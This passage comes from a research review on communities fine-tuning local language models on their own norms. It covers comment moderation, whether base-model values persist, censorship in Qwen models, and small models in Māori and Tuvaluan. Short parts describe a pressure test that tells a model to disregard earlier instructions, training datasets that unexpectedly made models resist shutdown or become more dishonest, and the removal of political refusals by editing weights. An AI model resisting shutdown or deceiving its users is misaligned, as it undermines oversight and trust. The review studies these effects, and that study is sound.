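Even so, training a separate model for each community raised AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.04 over training one model on all of them. Most of what the models learned seems to be common to these 15 communities. But the local models did slightly better with a fifteenth of the data, about 4,000 comments each compared with about 60,000 for the pooled model. The 4-billion-parameter models are less clear evidence about local training, because the paper says in one place that they were trained on community-specific data and in another that it leaves community-specific LoRA for future work.

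The advantage of those small models over GPT-4o is also less certain than the AUROC scores suggest. AUROC measures how well a model ranks examples, and the commercial models returned only a yes or no, which allows very little ranking. F1 needs only yes-or-no answers, and on F1 tuned Gemma without context did worse than GPT-4o with its best prompt. ModernBERT has a large lead on both measures.

The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and newer models have replaced all the commercial ones in the test. No prompt contained more than three examples from the community, although current models can take hundreds. Votes also depend on when someone posts a comment and how many people see it. Above all, the models only had to recognise comments that members had approved. A model could do that well and still give a user advice that the forum would vote down.

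*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested models on 12,149 questions drawn from 6,919 Reddit forums. Each question gives the model a description of the forum, a post and about four comments, and asks which comment members liked best. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did best at 40%, followed by GPT-4o at 39%. A forum member would also get some questions wrong, since the winning comment may have won because it was posted early.

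The models did far better at a different task, identifying which forum a set of comments and votes came from. GPT-4o got 84% right, and it kept 92% of that accuracy when the researchers removed the votes. This means it was mostly recognising the topic, which doesn't require knowing what the forum would approve of.

Accuracy also fell in forums with fewer subscribers, which is discouraging for small communities. Longer extracts from a forum's conversations improved accuracy more than a summary of its values did. Lin and Wei did fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on their community data, but they report its results only on a test of predicting individuals' survey answers. The fine-tuned model beat prompting on that test, but this doesn't show that it had learned the norms of any one forum.

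### Flagging comments that break the rules

Moderation is closer to real use, because a forum could start using the model immediately. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune small models for 15 popular Reddit forums, with 8,000 comments per forum, half of which moderators had removed. The models classified each new comment as undesirable or not, based on its text, the comment before it and the forum's rules.

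The best small model, Mistral NeMo, agreed with the moderators 78% of the time on average, compared with 66% for GPT-4o. It caught 78% of the comments that moderators had removed, while GPT-4o caught 45%. GPT-4o flagged far fewer comments, but its flags were correct about as often. On r/changemyview, a debating forum, the tuned models averaged 91%, while GPT-4o reached about 76% even with four examples in its prompt.

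These tests contained equal numbers of removed and permitted comments, but Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 5% of comments on popular forums are antisocial. If 50 of every 1,000 comments broke the rules, the tuned Mistral model, at its average rates, would catch 39 and wrongly flag about 209 others. GPT-4o would catch 22 and wrongly flag about 124. Only about 15% of either model's flags would be right, so a moderator would still have to check them, but the tuned model would miss far fewer rule-breaking comments.

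Models tuned for other forums sometimes matched a forum's moderators better than its own model did. On r/AskReddit, where the tuned models averaged 60%, models tuned for at least seven other forums did better than its own. Models trained on r/aww, a forum for pictures of cute animals, and r/nba, a basketball forum, agreed with r/movies moderators 80% of the time. Much of what moderators remove is probably unwelcome almost anywhere. The r/AskReddit result might also reflect inconsistent moderation, which Zhan and colleagues found on r/changemyview, where moderators removed some comments and left up nearly identical ones.

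The study also gives a practical argument for controlling the weights. Between May and August 2024, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the share of removed comments that it caught fell from 56% to 45%. The newer version missed 2,166 comments that the older one had handled correctly. A forum that relied on GPT-4o would have had its moderation changed without choosing it, while a model on the forum's own machine would have stayed the same.

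This is the best evidence here that cheap local tuning can teach a model a community's decisions, though the comments again come from 2016 and 2017 and GPT-4o is now an old model. The researchers also had thousands of past rulings by moderators with recognised authority. Most communities lack such a record, and a tribe, for example, rarely writes down every remark its elders disapprove of.

### A test of Sri Lankan values

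*LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly the whole process, from asking people about their values to testing tuned models. The study was run by university researchers and covers a country rather than a community, so it provides evidence about fine-tuning but none about ownership.

The researchers began with an online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English, which 205 people completed. It covered 51 possible values, and the researchers kept the 40 that more than half of respondents endorsed. Some results probably reflect the questions more than respondents' actual values. Only 8% appeared to endorse opposing corruption, and only 11% appeared to endorse democracy. In a pilot, many people had rated "political freedom" as unimportant when asked about it by name, but supported it more strongly when they read about a concrete situation.

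OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini then wrote the training examples. It sorted Sri Lankan news articles by value and turned them into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how it supports a value. Google Translate put them into Sinhala. In one example, a university brings in the police to deal with a student siege, and GPT-5-Mini's explanation was that this supports the Sri Lankan value of authority. Two thirds of respondents had endorsed authority in general, but nobody had asked them about the siege. Three Sri Lankan annotators checked a sample of 100 scenarios.

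In every explanation, the situation supports the value, so the training data contains no examples of people breaking a norm or of two norms in conflict. The list of values used to sort the news also includes eight that fewer than half of respondents endorsed, among them wealth, pride and peace.

The test has 1,000 questions in both languages. About half come from Sri Lankan school exams, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rest, which people then checked. Each question contains two statements, and the four permitted answers are that the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable. The table shows the share of correct answers, and "invalid" means the model gave none of the permitted answers.

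| Model | English | Sinhala | Overall | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untuned | 0.729 | 0.491 | 0.610 | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, full fine-tuning | 0.925 | 0.801 | 0.863 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.790 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untuned | 0.726 | 0.563 | 0.645 | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.736 | 1.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, untuned | 0.813 | 0.655 | 0.734 | 0.1% |
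| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 0.730 | 0.408 | 0.569 | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, untuned | 0.951 | 0.955 | 0.953 | 0% |

About half of the rise in accuracy from 0.610 to 0.863 may come from learning to answer in the right format. The untuned Qwen model had no instruction training and gave an invalid answer 18.2% of the time. About 75% of its valid answers were correct (0.610 / 0.818). Fine-tuning an instruction-trained version would have better separated learning the format from learning the community's norms.

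The English accuracy scores also need to be checked against macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four possible answers, because a model can't do well on macro-F1 by relying on the most common answer. The untuned 4-billion-parameter model got 74% of the English questions right but had a macro-F1 of only 0.21. A model that gave the same answer every time and was right 74% of the time would have the same macro-F1, with an F1 of 0.85 for that answer and zero for the other three. After LoRA training, both Qwen models still had almost the same accuracy and macro-F1, so LoRA seems to have taught them very little that the English test could detect. Full fine-tuning raised macro-F1 to between 0.84 and 0.87. In Sinhala, LoRA did clearly improve the smaller model.

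With the same LoRA settings and training data, Aya Expanse got worse at the test, most often by answering that neither statement was justifiable. But its written answers improved. Three bilingual Sri Lankan annotators scored a sample of its free answers out of ten, and its average rose from 5.3 to 8.8 in English and from 1.8 to 5.4 in Sinhala. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write explanations but not to choose between statements, because the training data contained explanations but no such choices.

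In the free-answer task, the model is given a value and has to explain how a situation supports it, so it never has to decide what is right. Aya's answers about Sri Lankan values became convincing while its choices got worse, so a community could misjudge its model by reading a few good answers. In English, the fully fine-tuned Qwen model's test score rose sharply, but its written answers barely improved, from 4.2 to 4.5.

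Without any fine-tuning on Sri Lankan data, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.953, higher than every fine-tuned model. This open-weight model can fit on a good gaming graphics card at four bits per weight. For this test, choosing a better base model would have helped more than fine-tuning a weaker one. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since an untuned 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 0.754, below the fully fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not fine-tune Gemma, and its score would have left little room to measure an improvement on this test.

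It is also unclear what the test measures. One question is how to deal peacefully with a colleague who is spreading false rumours about you, and the choices are to spread a similar rumour about him or to speak with him privately and calmly. Few communities would choose the rumour. Gemma got 96% of the English questions right when the researchers told it to answer as a Sri Lankan, and still got 94% right when they told it to answer by universal human values.

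Muthugala and colleagues say the test measures how well models apply widely shared values, not uniquely Sri Lankan ones, in Sri Lankan settings. Measuring this is useful, especially in Sinhala, where many models did much worse than in English. But the test can't show whether fine-tuning moves a model away from its maker's values, because the maker and Sri Lankans probably agree on most of the questions. Their "Sri Lankan" instruction also tells the model to follow Sinhalese Buddhist customs, which leaves out the country's Tamils, Muslims and Christians.

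### Judgement by the community itself

A search of the research literature found no trial in which a self-governing community fine-tuned a chatbot on its own norms and then judged the result. One may exist outside that literature, since a tribe or congregation has little reason to publish.

The closest study is *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, which trained models for communities including the eating-disorder support groups and Russian-language forums that document conflict. Human annotators, domain experts and other AI models consistently preferred these models' answers to those from ordinary fine-tuning or prompting. This is encouraging because the models had to write replies, not just recognise good ones. But an expert on eating disorders may want a different reply from the one a support group would accept. The communities also did not choose to build these models.

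A community could run a convincing trial of its tuned model cheaply. Members would read two answers to the same question, without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the one that better fits their norms. The tuned model should be compared with its own base model given the community's principles in the prompt, because if that does equally well, the community can skip the training. It should also be compared with a model tuned on another group's data. Otherwise, members might prefer the tuned model only because it sounds less like a corporate chatbot. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a similar control by checking models aligned with Ukrainian discourse against Russian discourse.

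The choice of test questions matters more than their number. Most should be cases where members have already disagreed with the base model, and some should cover subjects that the training data never mentioned. If two models are equally good, each will win between 40 and 60 of 100 comparisons about 95% of the time, so 58 wins would be weak evidence that one is better. With 400 comparisons, the range narrows to between 45% and 55%. At two minutes each, 400 comparisons would take about 13 hours in total, which a dozen volunteers could finish in an evening or two.

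Some questions should go to two members separately, to find out how often members agree. If they agree in only 75% of cases, a model that matches a member's choice 75% of the time does as well as another member would.

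## Which base-model values survive local fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can give members the answers they want on every question they think to ask and still reflect its original developer's values on everything else. Local fine-tuning overrides a base-model value only if it replaces that value with the community's own, which it may do in some contexts but not others. The table uses the example of a forum that wants its model to advise leaving a violent partner.

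| Where the model might change | How the forum could check |
|---|---|
| Trained questions | Ask about posts like those in the training data |
| New questions about the same norm | Ask about a violent brother or flatmate |
| Under pressure, or after further training | Have a user insist that the partner is sorry, or ask again after training the model on something else |
| Leanings nobody trained on | Ask about religion, money or politics |

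Not every community needs all four. A forum may not mind if its model keeps the base model's political views. A tribe that objects to a foreign company's values in general would want those views changed too, and the evidence suggests that they are the hardest to change.

### Trained questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran experiments that bear on all four. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on reworded versions of some questions and kept the rest for testing. One training set contained only Democratic answers, another only Republican ones, and nine more mixed the two in steps of ten percentage points. They then scored each model:

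agreement score = answers matching Democrats ÷ (answers matching Democrats + answers matching Republicans)

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each party equally often. On the trained questions, supervised fine-tuning could give Llama 3.1 8B almost any score, from 0.00 to 0.99 depending on the training mixture. This took fewer than 5,000 examples, which the researchers produced by rewording each question 25 ways. A community could do the same by having its members answer a few hundred questions once, then using a commercial model to reword the questions.

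The models also exaggerated the majority's share of answers. A training set with 70% Democratic answers produced a model that gave the Democratic answer more than 70% of the time. The effect remained when the researchers counted the probability of every answer instead of only the most likely one. It mostly disappeared when they trained the models to reason before answering. A community may therefore include its minority's answers in the training data and still get a model that under-represents them.

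A community usually starts from a model that already leans one way. Liu and colleagues simulated this by giving Llama a party preference and then training it again on a new mixture. When the second round was supervised fine-tuning, a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic could cancel any starting preference. DPO kept more of the old preference; an even mixture hardly moved the model, and cancelling an extreme preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. When the sequence included reinforcement learning, some models could not get back to a neutral 0.5 with any mixture.

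This favours supervised fine-tuning for a community that wants to reverse a leaning. But the researchers had created the preference themselves with a few thousand multiple-choice answers, and a leaning learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining may be harder to remove.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked when a model's stances settle by asking Llama and Qwen models 550 questions at regular points during training. The questions covered 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each written answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning set the stances quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions,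 made the answers more supportive instead. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach opinions. But WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers, and the new model learned to do the same.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular sets of preference pairs and found that stances changed much less. They call the change minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions and differed mostly in style and length.

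To test this, they had a model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. When they marked the opposing answers instead, the model moved only partway toward opposition, because it had rarely expressed that stance before. This fits the formula for the base model's pull. Reinforcement learning with a reward model hardly changed the stance in either direction.

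The two replies in each of a forum's preference pairs should therefore have the same tone but different verdicts. Pairs taken directly from votes often won't fit this pattern, because an upvoted reply may be funnier or shorter than an ignored one while giving the same advice.

### New questions about the same norm

Bhatia and colleagues drew their test questions and training prompts from different collections, so the 53-point rise also shows that a trained stance can carry over to new questions on the same topic. Liu and colleagues found a weaker effect. On questions not used in training, their models moved towards the party that dominated the training data, but less than on the trained questions. The shift levelled off once one party supplied about 70% of the examples.

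The held-out questions covered other issues that divide the parties. The models had probably learned in pretraining which opinions go together in each American party, so Democratic answers on some issues were enough to suggest the Democratic answers on others. A tribe can't count on this, because its views on marriage, land and the authority of elders may form a combination that rarely appears on the web. Its model would probably need examples on each subject.

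VASTU and LKValues also tested their tuned models on new comments and new questions. But neither study separated out the cases where the community disagreed with the base model, which are the ones that test whether fine-tuning overrides the base model's values.

### Pressure and further training

Liu and colleagues also tried to make their models switch to the other party's answers. They told a model that some source endorsed the other party's answer, or instructed it to disregard earlier instructions and choose that answer. Separately, they trained it further on the other party's answers. The table shows how often versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had gone through two stages of training gave up an answer that matched their preferred party.

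| Preference after first stage | Preference after second stage | Switched when told of an endorsement | Switched when instructed to | Switched after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | 0% | 2% | 20% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 2% | 14% | 26% |
| Republican | Democratic | 1% | 2% | 37% |
| Democratic | Republican | 2% | 6% | 35% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 9% | 39% | 29% |
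| Neutral | Republican | 2% | 10% | 36% |

The third and fourth rows correspond to a community that reverses its base model's leaning. Reversed models were about as firm in conversation as models that had leaned the same way all along, but further training undid more of their answers. The gap widened with three stages of training, when further training switched 62% to 83% of the answers of reversed models, compared with 25% to 28% for models that had kept their first preference. These figures come from one model and one subject, but they suggest that the next round of training threatens a reversed norm more than users' arguments do.

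In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues offer a reason why fine-tuning might be easy to undo. They call a language model elastic, meaning that further training tends to return it to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Their theory treats the model as compressing all its training data together. When new data arrive, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

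rate at which the fit worsens ∝ 1 ÷ size of the dataset

If a base model were trained on 15 trillion tokens and the community added 15 million, the fit to the community's examples would worsen about a million times faster than the fit to the pretraining text. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because the result holds only up to a constant factor and depends on an assumption about the data that Ji and colleagues say needs testing. The theory also doesn't account for the order of training. The community's examples come last, which gives them far more influence than their share of the text suggests.

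In their first test of the idea, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models in three steps, saved a copy after each step, and had each copy write answers. Training a later copy on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier copy on the later one's answers. This held in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. It suggests that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one, but the earlier copies' answers may just have been easier to predict.

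The second test trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The more positive reviews a model had trained on, the faster its writing turned negative at first, before the change levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. So a community can't protect a norm just by training on it more heavily.

However, the second round of training pushed the models directly towards negative reviews. Neither test shows that a model drifts back when a community trains it on something unrelated, such as place names. A model's weights also don't change when people use it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and argues that the new examples most at odds with the tuned model's predictions do the most to make it drift back. A community could look for such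 examples before each new round of training. It could also mix some of the old norm examples into the new data, although *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) suggests this for future work and does not test it.

### Leanings that nobody trained on

In the most detailed study of inherited values, Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They gave each model 27 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and 27 about the worst thing, and had it score single words as answers. They used lists in which psychologists had already sorted words into categories, including agency, which covers individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family").

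Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The difference was moderate and relative. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. On a second set of word lists, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity.

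Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the language models underneath, including versions with no instruction training, so it began in pretraining. To compare two language models directly, they scored each word by

score = ½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the word and q is the probability that Llama gives it. The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the results. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 60%, the score is about 0.63, and a negative score would mean that Gemma favours the word. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love". The gap generally grew with model size.

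The researchers then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma chat models, using identical preference pairs and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during training. With about 77,000 pairs, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed, but with roughly 100,000 pairs it did close. A reward model built on Qwen leaned even more towards communion than Gemma's, and it still differed from Llama's after training on 106,000 pairs, the most tested. There was also a marked gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

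At two minutes each, 100,000 pairs would take a small community about 3,300 hours. That is 11 hours from every member of a community of 300, or more than two and a half years for a dozen volunteers giving two hours a week. Even then, closing the gap would make the choice of base model irrelevant only for these two categories of words. Christian and colleagues caution that other values might need more data.

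This is good evidence that a base model's leanings can survive a lot of training, but it doesn't show that a community needs 100,000 judgements to change one norm. The experiments tested reward models, which a community can avoid by using supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Most of the answers were single words, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer ones. Most importantly, the preference data came from people choosing the better of two chatbot answers on many subjects, and few of those choices can have had much to do with freedom or love.

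Fine-tuning can change a value with far fewer examples when the data targets it. To check their scoring formula, Christian and colleagues made a version of Gemma 2 2B that favoured authority. They paired ten words, including "obedience", "tradition" and "duty", with 36 versions of the question about the greatest thing. They then used LoRA to train the model on the resulting 360 examples 50 times. The trained model answered each of the nine held-out versions with one of the ten words.

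One person could write 360 such examples in a day or two. The test shows that a small, targeted dataset can replace a model's default answer, while a large general one may not change a broad leaning. But the held-out questions were only rewordings, so the test doesn't show whether the model would, for instance, side with a parent against a teenager.

Murthy and colleagues studied a leaning closer to everyday manners, the balance between honesty and kindness. In their test, a friend asks how a cake tasted, and the speaker privately thinks it deserves one star out of five. The model chooses among eight replies, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight a model gives to three goals:

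value of a reply = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

The last term covers how honest or kind the speaker wants to appear. The researchers trained a Qwen and a Llama chat model on each of two preference datasets, using either DPO or reinforcement learning, for eight combinations in all. Data that stressed truthfulness raised the weight on information, and data that stressed harmlessness generally raised the weight on kindness. These weights changed most in the first quarter of training. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama throughout, regardless of the data or method.

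Reinforcement learning brought all the models to about the same balance between appearing honest and appearing kind, so the base model didn't decide everything. The training data were again general, and the models trained on them only once. Both base models had also already been instruction-tuned by their makers, so the lasting difference may not come entirely from pretraining. Still, a tribe with its own rules about when to spare someone's feelings should write examples that test those rules, because general training may not change the base model's balance much.

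A maker's fine-tuning can also give a model leanings that the maker never advertised. Nuti and colleagues found a way to scale fine-tuning's contribution to a model's calculation. When they increased it by 25% in Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. They infer that those beliefs were well represented in the fine-tuning data. A tribe trying to get away from missionaries' norms would not welcome that leaning, though a congregation might.

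### Political slant in Chinese base models

Many developers build on Qwen, so its political refusals are a practical test of which values carry over into fine-tuned models. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a report from the anoni.net community, describes a test in which the company Interpretic AI put 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese to Qwen3.8-27B. Another language model classified 98 of the answers as censored.

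*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) explains that a restriction in a model's weights carries over to every copy and every fine-tuned version, unlike a filter on a company's own service. Its experiments could not, in general, distinguish such restrictions from filters, but they did find political differences in refusals among open-weight models.

Tests of models that others derived from Chinese ones have had mixed results. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 censored, and found that the censorship carried over imperfectly to models trained on R1's answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found much less censorship in the full R1 than an earlier study had found in Qwen models trained this way. It suggests that the smaller versions may have had stricter moderation. Another possibility is that Qwen's own refusals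 survived the training.

People who set out to remove the refusals have had more success. Interpretic AI edited Qwen3.8-27B's weights and reported that the number of censored answers fell from 98 to 4. Hirundo retrained a Qwen coding model to remove such behaviour, and on its own test the share of censored, biased or propagandistic answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. Both companies tested their own modified models, and Interpretic AI gave few details of its method. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the English edition of the anoni.net report, had found no independent replication as of 1 November.

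Refusals can also return after training appears to have removed them. The American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained to answer political questions. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter version at full precision and in a compressed form that stores each weight in eight bits. The compressed model refused ten groups of topics, and the full-precision model refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service used the compressed model. Small communities usually compress models further, to four bits per weight, so they should test the exact file that members will use.

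These studies cover models trained on R1's answers and models whose developers tried to remove the refusals. None of them compared a Chinese model's political answers before and after tuning it on a community's unrelated material. The refusals would probably survive such training, since nothing in the data would discourage them.

A community might avoid some of the problem by starting from a base model, which has had no instruction training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to match the internal activity of the instruction-trained version on harmless prompts. The match also held on most other subjects but failed on topics that are sensitive in China. The same procedure on Llama 2 showed no such exception. This suggests that the exception came from Qwen's later training, although the same topics also stood out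 in an early DeepSeek base model.

The language of the question also affects how much a model censors. The anoni.net report cites the research project SpeechMap, which found in 2025 that Qwen3 models censored most thoroughly in Chinese, also in English, and only patchily in Finnish. A tribe should therefore test its model in both its own language and English. The questions should go beyond Chinese politics. The audit of R1 found the clearest signs of suppression in prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or urged people to act, so a tribe planning a protest over land might encounter the same suppression.

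Chinese models also differ from one another. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the evidence. Models from other countries have political slants too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia by asking them in six languages about political figures. It found refusals or omissions in all of them, mostly suited to the audience in the developer's home country. Switching from Qwen to Llama would change the slant a community inherits, but probably wouldn't remove it.

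### Side effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change far more than a community intended. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists several known cases. Models trained on outdated bird names began to answer as if they lived in the nineteenth century. Training on insecure computer code led to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. A dataset of business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The bird-name case suggests a particular risk for language projects. A tribe that trains a chatbot on recordings of elders born in the nineteenth century wants their language and judgement, but might also get a model that answers medical questions as if the year were 1900.

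Ye and colleagues built software to search for more such datasets. It found 6,575 sets of about 150 prompts and answers that read like ordinary training data but produced one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. The search used a Qwen model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the datasets had the same effect on larger models and models from other families.

People are bad at spotting these effects in advance. When machine-learning researchers read a sample of the datasets and tried to pick the behaviour each would cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading commercial model was right 86% of the time. A community could ask such a model to review its training data, but would have to send the data to the company that runs the model.

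The number of datasets doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the software was searching for it. A dataset also counted as a success if the behaviour became clearly more common, even if it still appeared in only a small share of answers. A community's ordinary examples may well have no serious side effects, but the community can't tell just by reading them.

Training data can pass on values even when it contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had Llama models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 school maths problems, then trained smaller models on the answers. Each smaller model moved towards the preferences of the model whose answers it was trained on. The same happened with two other sets of questions unrelated to the surveys. A community that has a commercial model write neutral-looking exercises, such as grammar drills, may therefore pass some of that model's leanings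 on to its own model. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's existing safeguards, so a community should retest them before members use the model.

LoRA makes side effects easier to find, because whoever runs the model can switch the adapter off. Lin recommends checking which behaviours change when fine-tuning is applied or removed. A community could ask the model a few hundred questions, mostly on subjects missing from the training data, both with the adapter on and with it off. Members would then need to read only the pairs of answers that differ in substance. Asking each question several times would help them tell a real change from normal variation between answers.

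## What a locally owned model can and cannot do compared with the largest models

Once a community has a model that follows its norms, members will compare it with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. How far it lags behind them depends on how open-weight models compare with closed ones, how much capability a model loses by being small enough to run locally, and how well it handles the community's language.

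### Three gaps in ability

Chinese models, which lead among open-weight models, are two to five months behind closed models, according to 凤凰网's summary of a 2026 Hugging Face report. But few communities could run the best open-weight models, since a flagship such as Meta's Muse Spark Open needs about a terabyte of memory.

A community usually gives up more by choosing a smaller model. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight chat models on 12 benchmarks in Māori. These include exam questions on academic and professional subjects, each with four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25%. They also include translation, which is scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with a human translation.

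| Model | Exam questions | Reading | Translation into Māori | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.1 | 25.6 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.5 | 47.9 | 36.9 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.6 | 50.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 34.6 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained on Māori | 47.6 | 50.7 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained on Māori | 52.5 | 62.8 | 49.6 | 52.3 |

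Going from 4 to 27 billion parameters raised the untuned Gemma's exam score by almost 20 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss is more than four times as large as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma but did worse than the smallest Gemma, probably because it had learned little Māori. It also scored lower than random guessing would on the reading test, so it may have had trouble with the answer format. Zamir and colleagues did not test today's largest open-weight models, so the table doesn't show how much better the best of them are at Māori than a model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

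A model usually performs much worse in a small language than in English. The pretrained version of Gemma 3 4B averaged 65.2 on English tests and 40.0 on tests in Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi. Further training on Chichewa raised the Chichewa average to 51.8, closing nearly half the gap, though the English and Chichewa averages don't cover exactly the same tests.

Large closed models have also done worse in less widely spoken languages. In *LAG-MMLU*, Etori, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave exam questions to OpenAI's o1, which got 92.8% right in English, 88.8% in Latvian and 70.8% in Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap. Two other large models of the time, Llama 70B and Mistral Large, scored only 41% and 36% and did poorly in both Latvian and Giriama. An open-weight model that is a few months behind in English may therefore be much further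 behind in a community's own language.

### Narrow tasks where small models lead

The Māori-language models in the table come from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab. Zamir and colleagues trained Gemma on about 745 million tokens, of which a third was Māori web text, a third was English web text machine-translated into Māori, and the rest was English. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 2.9 points higher on average than the untuned 27-billion-parameter model.

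About half of that lead comes from one test, on popular misconceptions, where the larger model did unusually badly. Nine of the 12 tests were machine-translated, which may have favoured the small model because it was trained on machine-translated Māori. On the exam questions, which professionals had translated, the untuned larger model was still 7 points ahead. It also solved 42% of school maths problems, compared with 28% for the small model. The small model had become better at translating Māori but had not caught up in knowledge or reasoning.

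This model is not locally owned either. The Māori web text came from large-scale crawls, and a large language model rewrote it for clarity before training, so even the sentences Māori people had written reached Gemma in another model's wording.

Tuvaluan has about 11,000 speakers. *We beat GPT-5.4 at Tuvaluan* reports that a model trained on 342,000 pairs of Tuvaluan and English texts beat GPT-5.4 on six of seven groups of tasks, which included translation, chat, question answering and summarising. It reports a score of 41.8 for the model and 36.1 for GPT-5.4.

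The makers assembled the training data, designed the comparison and ran it themselves. Their measure, chrF++, counts the short sequences of letters and words that an answer shares with a reference answer. This works fairly well for translation, but a good chat reply may share few words with the reference. The makers quote approving text messages from Tuvaluan speakers but give no systematic ratings. It is plausible that the local model translates better, because GPT-5.4 had probably seen little Tuvaluan, but independent speakers would have to judge the answers to test the claim about chat. GPT-5.4 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

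The makers won an Nvidia desktop computer at a hackathon and plan to send it to Tuvalu so people there can run the model themselves. This would give Tuvaluans control of a machine and a copy of the weights. For other endangered languages, the makers plan to scrape text and publish it on Hugging Face, a practice Te Hiku would not accept for Māori.

Small models have a stronger record on tasks with few possible answers, such as flagging forum comments, where cheap tuned models beat GPT-4o. In *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, the Waikato researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish Māori written by people from machine-translated Māori. It was right about 98% of the time, although it tended to label short sentences as machine-translated. A tribe could use such a tool to screen training text, though the researchers didn't compare it with a large model. Tanner and Kerry mention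 small models for African languages that beat larger ones at judging whether a text is positive or negative, but one of the larger models had been trained only on English, which made it easier to beat.

### Whether Te Hiku's speech recogniser still leads

No published test appears to compare Te Hiku's speech recogniser with a large company's on the same recordings. Scoop (2024) reported that Te Hiku's language tools were 92% accurate and called them the best in the world, but gave no figures for competing tools. Leoni and colleagues compared the recogniser only with its own earlier versions, on recordings Te Hiku had chosen.

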